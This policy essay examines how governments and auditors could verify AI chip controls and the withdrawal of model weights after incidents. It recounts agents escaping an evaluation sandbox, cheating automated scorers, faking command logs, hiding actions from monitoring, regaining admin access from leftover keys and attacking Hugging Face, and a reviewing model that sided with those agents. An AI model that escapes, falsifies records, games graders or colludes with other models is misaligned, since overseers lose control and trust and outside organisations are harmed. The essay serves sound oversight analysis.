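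The act would be weaker than "chip tracking" suggests. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site, and gives it up to a year to impose one. ZDNet Korea reports that this version requires neither location technology nor a remote off switch, and that it lets the department waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

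Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give a cheating customer time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is good. The Act's text doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the department could fix this in its rules.

The act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not create a register of chips inside the United States. After an incident at an American company, a government would probably want a domestic register first. The Commerce Department would have to collect that information under other powers or a new law.

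Location alone does not show who is using a chip, because a developer in China can rent one in another country over the internet. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts renting its existing chips to such companies. Checking compliance means examining contracts and customers as well as buildings.

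### Objections from companies, customers and states

The chip industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can report where its chips are, which makes it difficult to argue that tracking is impossible.

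In one common design for tracking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, but it won't identify the building. Scher and colleagues warn that current chips are probably not secure against a determined state, and that owners could refuse software updates that add tracking. Tracking should therefore work better against small smugglers than against a government.

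Companies also worry about cost and competition. If American chips come with inspections, some customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't require them. This objection applies more to one country acting alone than to an agreement that covers all the main manufacturers. Compensation could reduce the cost to existing owners, and the US Constitution would require it if the government took chips for public use.

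The privacy objection depends on what inspectors check. A location check doesn't need to reveal what a chip is computing, but verifying that a chip is not training a prohibited model might expose trade secrets or customers' data. Baker and colleagues propose methods that keep this information confidential and would apply them only to very large projects. Engineers still have to build these methods, so in the first months companies would have to trust the inspectors or switch off their chips.

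States have reason to fear that another government could disable their chips remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would help a state only if it or an ally were one of those parties. Military data centres are a particular difficulty. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but admit that other countries may find this unfair. It would also leave the weakest monitoring at some of the places that rivals distrust most.

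A register of data centres could also be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in other states being able to disable chips more easily when they are in a few known places, but a state that feared an attack would see a reason not to declare its sites. It could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its register and reveal one site at a time, as researchers have proposed for North Korea's weapons. This would mainly protect smaller sites, since satellites can already find most of the large ones.

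## Withdrawing model weights and capabilities after an incident

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether someone inside has copied a model's weights. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Before ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous model, a government needs to know who else might have a copy.

### Who has the weights

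If only the developer has the weights and customers use the model over the internet, the developer can withdraw it within minutes by switching off the service. Customers can confirm that the model no longer responds, but not that the developer's staff have stopped running it. A model can do harm before its release, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Some developers also give weights to cloud companies, which run the model in their own data centres. The developer can tell each company to delete its copy and confirm the deletion, and inspectors can compare the confirmations with the developer's record of what it sent out. That record won't include backups or modified versions that a cloud company made.

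After a theft, the developer can fix the weakness that let the thief in, and police may seize a drive, but neither shows that the thief made only one copy. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people may have downloaded them lawfully. Weights shared with a limited group can also quickly become public. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

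| Who has the weights | What an order can withdraw | Who can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Public access, and internal use if the developer cooperates | Customers for public access, inspectors on site for the rest | Copies that staff made without permission |
| Several companies | Each recorded copy | Inspectors with the transfer records | Unrecorded backups and modified versions |
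| A thief | Any copy that police find | Police and intelligence agencies, in part | Every other copy |
| Anyone who downloaded them | The official download page | Anyone, for the page | Every downloaded copy |

### Why a hash can't prove deletion

An inspector can compute a hash of the model's file, which is a short string, and search a company's drives for any file with the same hash. A match identifies a copy with near certainty. But changing one weight very slightly produces a completely different hash and leaves the model working as before. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two also changes the hash, and shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, usually with only a modest loss of quality. An encrypted copy won't match either, and it looks like random data. The inspector also has to know which drives to search.

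Hashes are more useful for confirming that evaluators test the right model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the model in a protected area of the chip, which could show that evaluators are testing the weights the company deploys. They warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

Encryption can make copies of model weights unusable even if nobody can find them. If a company encrypts every stored copy with a key that exists only in one tamper-resistant device, destroying the device makes all the copies useless, including any that a thief took in encrypted form. But the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a decrypted copy saved elsewhere would still work after the device is destroyed. An inspector who arrives after an incident can't easily show that nobody saved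 one.

### The prototype OpenAI locked away

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym evaluation to measure how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards turned off. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task step by step, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in a shared service for installing software. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

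OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

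OpenAI kept Sol in service with its normal safeguards, which it believes would have prevented the attack. Staff reported that by 23 July they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models and locked the weights. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, from the same family. OpenAI owned the systems and had a strong incentive to find all the copies, but it still missed one at first.

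OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Restricting the weights rather than deleting them was probably the right choice, since deletion would have destroyed evidence. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the prototype, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. A better arrangement would let investigators test a locked model under supervision.

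Locking the weights also did not remove the key material and attack code that the agents had left in a shared cache. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to regain administrator access. Files like these can give another model a capability it might not have developed alone, so a withdrawal order should cover them too.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the lockdown as an arms inspector would. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings about the attack, but it was working for OpenAI's side. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, though almost all the data came from those seven days. The lockdown happened ten days after the period ended, and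 the review did not cover the planned remedies.

### Logs, storage sites and insiders

Access logs can show which accounts read the weights and when, which helps inspectors decide whom to question. But an administrator may be able to edit the log, and the July attack showed that a model might try to as well. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked records of commands. The fakes they spotted were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A company should therefore send its logs to a system that neither the model nor the people under investigation can change.

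Comparing two separate records is a good way to check whether either is complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though OpenAI supplied both records. Inspectors could similarly compare a company's storage logs with its network logs, since a large transfer should appear in both. This would still miss a transfer that neither system recorded.

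Inspectors have to trust fewer logs when fewer places store the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that centre closely. Slow outgoing connections would help, because copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Customers could still use the model, since text answers need very little data. Slow connections protect only weights that have never left the building, and someone could still carry out a drive.

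Insiders may know about a copy that the logs missed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to an American programme that has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 for reporting financial fraud, and suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A hidden data centre needs many people, but one engineer can hide a drive without telling anyone, so rewards are more likely to expose a team using hidden weights than a copy that nobody is using.

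### Deletion on the company's word

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on data they should not have used. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, over its use of customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The order required the company to delete the resulting models and algorithms within 90 days, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn written statement. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

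Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so the signer has a good reason to check that it is true. But the FTC gets no direct evidence about a copy that the signer missed or hid. This may be good enough for the FTC, which largely wants to stop companies from profiting from the data, since a company can't earn much from a model it has to keep secret. A single forgotten copy matters much more when the model can attack computer networks.

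Asking more people to sign would help a little. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly attest that no prohibited research is under way, and a company could do the same for deletion. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of refusing to sign a false statement, there would be a 41% chance that at least one refused. Scher considers the method cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who would presumably choose the signatories carefully or keep them ignorant.

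### Keeping a model but limiting what it can do

A developer that still controls access can leave a model running and withhold its most dangerous uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers would at first get advanced cybersecurity help from Astra, its newest model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also screens conversations and restricts suspicious accounts. These measures would not stop someone who had stolen the weights, since they could run the model without the screening and train it to stop refusing.

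Unlearning is meant to solve this by removing the capability from the weights themselves. Developers train the model further so that it can no longer answer questions about, say, making a pathogen more dangerous, but keeps its other abilities.

Tests suggest that models often retain knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. When tested on other facts in the set, which could not be guessed from the first ones, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, a very small amount.

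Leaving dangerous material out from the beginning works better than trying to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from their models' training data. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, although they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question. The models were small by current standards. This method can't repair an existing model after an incident, because the developer has to train a new one from scratch.

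A developer that applies unlearning to a model still has the original version. Restricting the capability therefore still requires locking away or deleting the original, and it is difficult to prove that no copy remains.

Evaluators can show that a capability is present by getting the model to use it once. A failure could mean that the capability is gone, the evaluators prompted the model poorly, or the model recognised the test and held back. Even if every test were fair, 100 tests with no success would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

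Evaluators could make a negative result more useful by stating how hard they tried to restore the capability. If a government is told that the capability did not return after 10,000 steps of retraining, it has some idea of what a thief would have to spend, which it couldn't learn from being told only that the model failed the test.

### The pauses of August and September

Companies can also restrict a capability by delaying the training that would produce it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

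This pause would have been hard to see from outside. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. The data centres would have kept drawing power, so a power meter alone could not have shown that one kind of training had stopped. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra. This statement confirms what OpenAI told the government but doesn't verify what its computers were doing.

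OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates that disclosure to 23 October. Anyone who relied on the company's public statements could therefore have believed that the pause was still in force for three weeks after it ended.

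OpenAI used the time to let teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. METR and Redwood separately reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every such weakness in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

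OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had described the earlier Astra as its best model yet at staying within such limits, so a good result for one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

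In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| What the company restricted | What outsiders could confirm | Had the restriction ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prototype, July | Details of the attack, but not the lockdown | Still in force in OpenAI's August report, later status unclear |
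| Training of OpenAI's latest models, August | That OpenAI had told the White House of a delay to Astra | Mostly, with the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | Little beyond OpenAI's own account | Yes, on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | That the public could not use it, but not whether staff did | Not by early October |
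| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and riskier training | Cancelled tests, for any outside partner involved | Training pause lasted several weeks, status of the evaluations unclear |

The public could check a delayed release most easily, but a delay does the least about internal use, where the July attack began.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could have watched staff lock the weights in July or confirmed in August which training runs had stopped. If their contract allowed it, they could also have told the public in October that the pause was over.

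Evaluators might also have noticed the danger earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. The leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not know how significant the board was. An evaluator who could read all three teams' reports might have connected them, although OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity and did not make the connection.

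The August investigation suggests the limits evaluators could face. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask for data rather than search the company's systems. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. To protect intellectual property, it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the gaps they pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI.

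Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. Sol had taken part in the attack. They say that it often sided with the agents it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator who relies on a company's own model to inspect that company is not fully independent, even if the people involved are honest. A model from another developer would be better, if the company would let it see the transcripts.

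A commenter on LessWrong, where the investigators also published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted a legal duty to accept investigation after serious incidents. METR has proposed that investigators also look for the cause in a model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations could take weeks or months.

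Companies can reasonably object to full openness because an evaluator's notes could contain trade secrets or working attack methods. That justifies keeping some details from the public for a while, but not keeping them from the evaluator or preventing the evaluator from saying whether a promised restriction is in place.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth. Continuous monitoring costs more. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing needed to run the monitored models. A smaller developer might struggle to pay that, and a company that does pay may fear losing ground to one that doesn't.

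### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

An auditor could help after an incident by comparing the list of checkpoints with storage records, checking that each deletion took place and reporting gaps to the board. But financial auditors work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, and no comparable standard exists for concluding that no copies of a model remain. If a company can also choose its auditor, limit the questions and keep the report private, the audit will mostly inform the company itself.

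Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. Axios notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, then rolled this back in February 2026. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A government could then penalise a company for locking the auditor out without having to prove that the company had kept a hidden copy. The accord cannot impose such a rule because it is neither a law nor a binding contract.

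### Restricting the research

Withdrawing one model achieves little if its developer can soon build another. Scher therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable, but leaves open exactly which research to ban. He lists 28 mechanisms, five of which he doesn't consider verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
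|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, search warrants | Someone has to notice the project |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, records kept for inspection | Staff may work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training runs and on what models are asked to do | Undeclared chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models, methods and data | 3 | Stronger security for weights | It can't recall what has already spread |

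Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, while automated checks would work best at declared companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the rest. Inspectors would still need to know that it had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. After the July attack, they would also want to know that it wasn't cooperating with the models it was checking.

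His most practical idea is to review every training run on monitored chips for new methods. A secret team could develop a method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If the team used a declared cluster, the review would expose the method.

Small experiments would be much harder to stop. Scher cites research finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods used in two leading models. The proposed chip treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people now have the skills to use a small cluster well, and inspectors could concentrate on them. Once AI systems can do most of the research themselves, a hidden project would need very few people, so few would be in a position to reveal it.

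Some of the mechanisms on Scher's list, such as polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers, could also help a government target critics or suppress legitimate work. Scher warns about this and describes whistleblower programmes as minimally invasive. Polygraphs seem the easiest to leave out, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

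### Retraining what was deleted

A developer that deletes a model's weights normally still has the training data, the code and staff who know how to use them, so it can train the model again if it has enough chips. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the limit in the proposed treaty. At the treaty's assumed speeds, retraining it would take about 120 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents or 12 days on 100,000. If the computing needed keeps falling threefold each year, then three years later 10,000 H100-equivalents could retrain it in four and a half days.

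Verified deletion therefore delays a developer by only a few weeks or months unless someone also monitors its chips. Deleting the training data and code would add some delay, but these can be copied just as weights can, and staff would remember much of what they had learned. Other developers may also catch up on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those behind the July attack.

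Retraining does not necessarily bring back everything that made a model dangerous. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the prototype had rewarded attempts to cheat, and that these attempts became more common during the run. A new model with the same skills but better-chosen rewards might be less likely to attack another company. Permanently deleting the prototype could therefore be worthwhile, even though other models will soon be able to do what it did.
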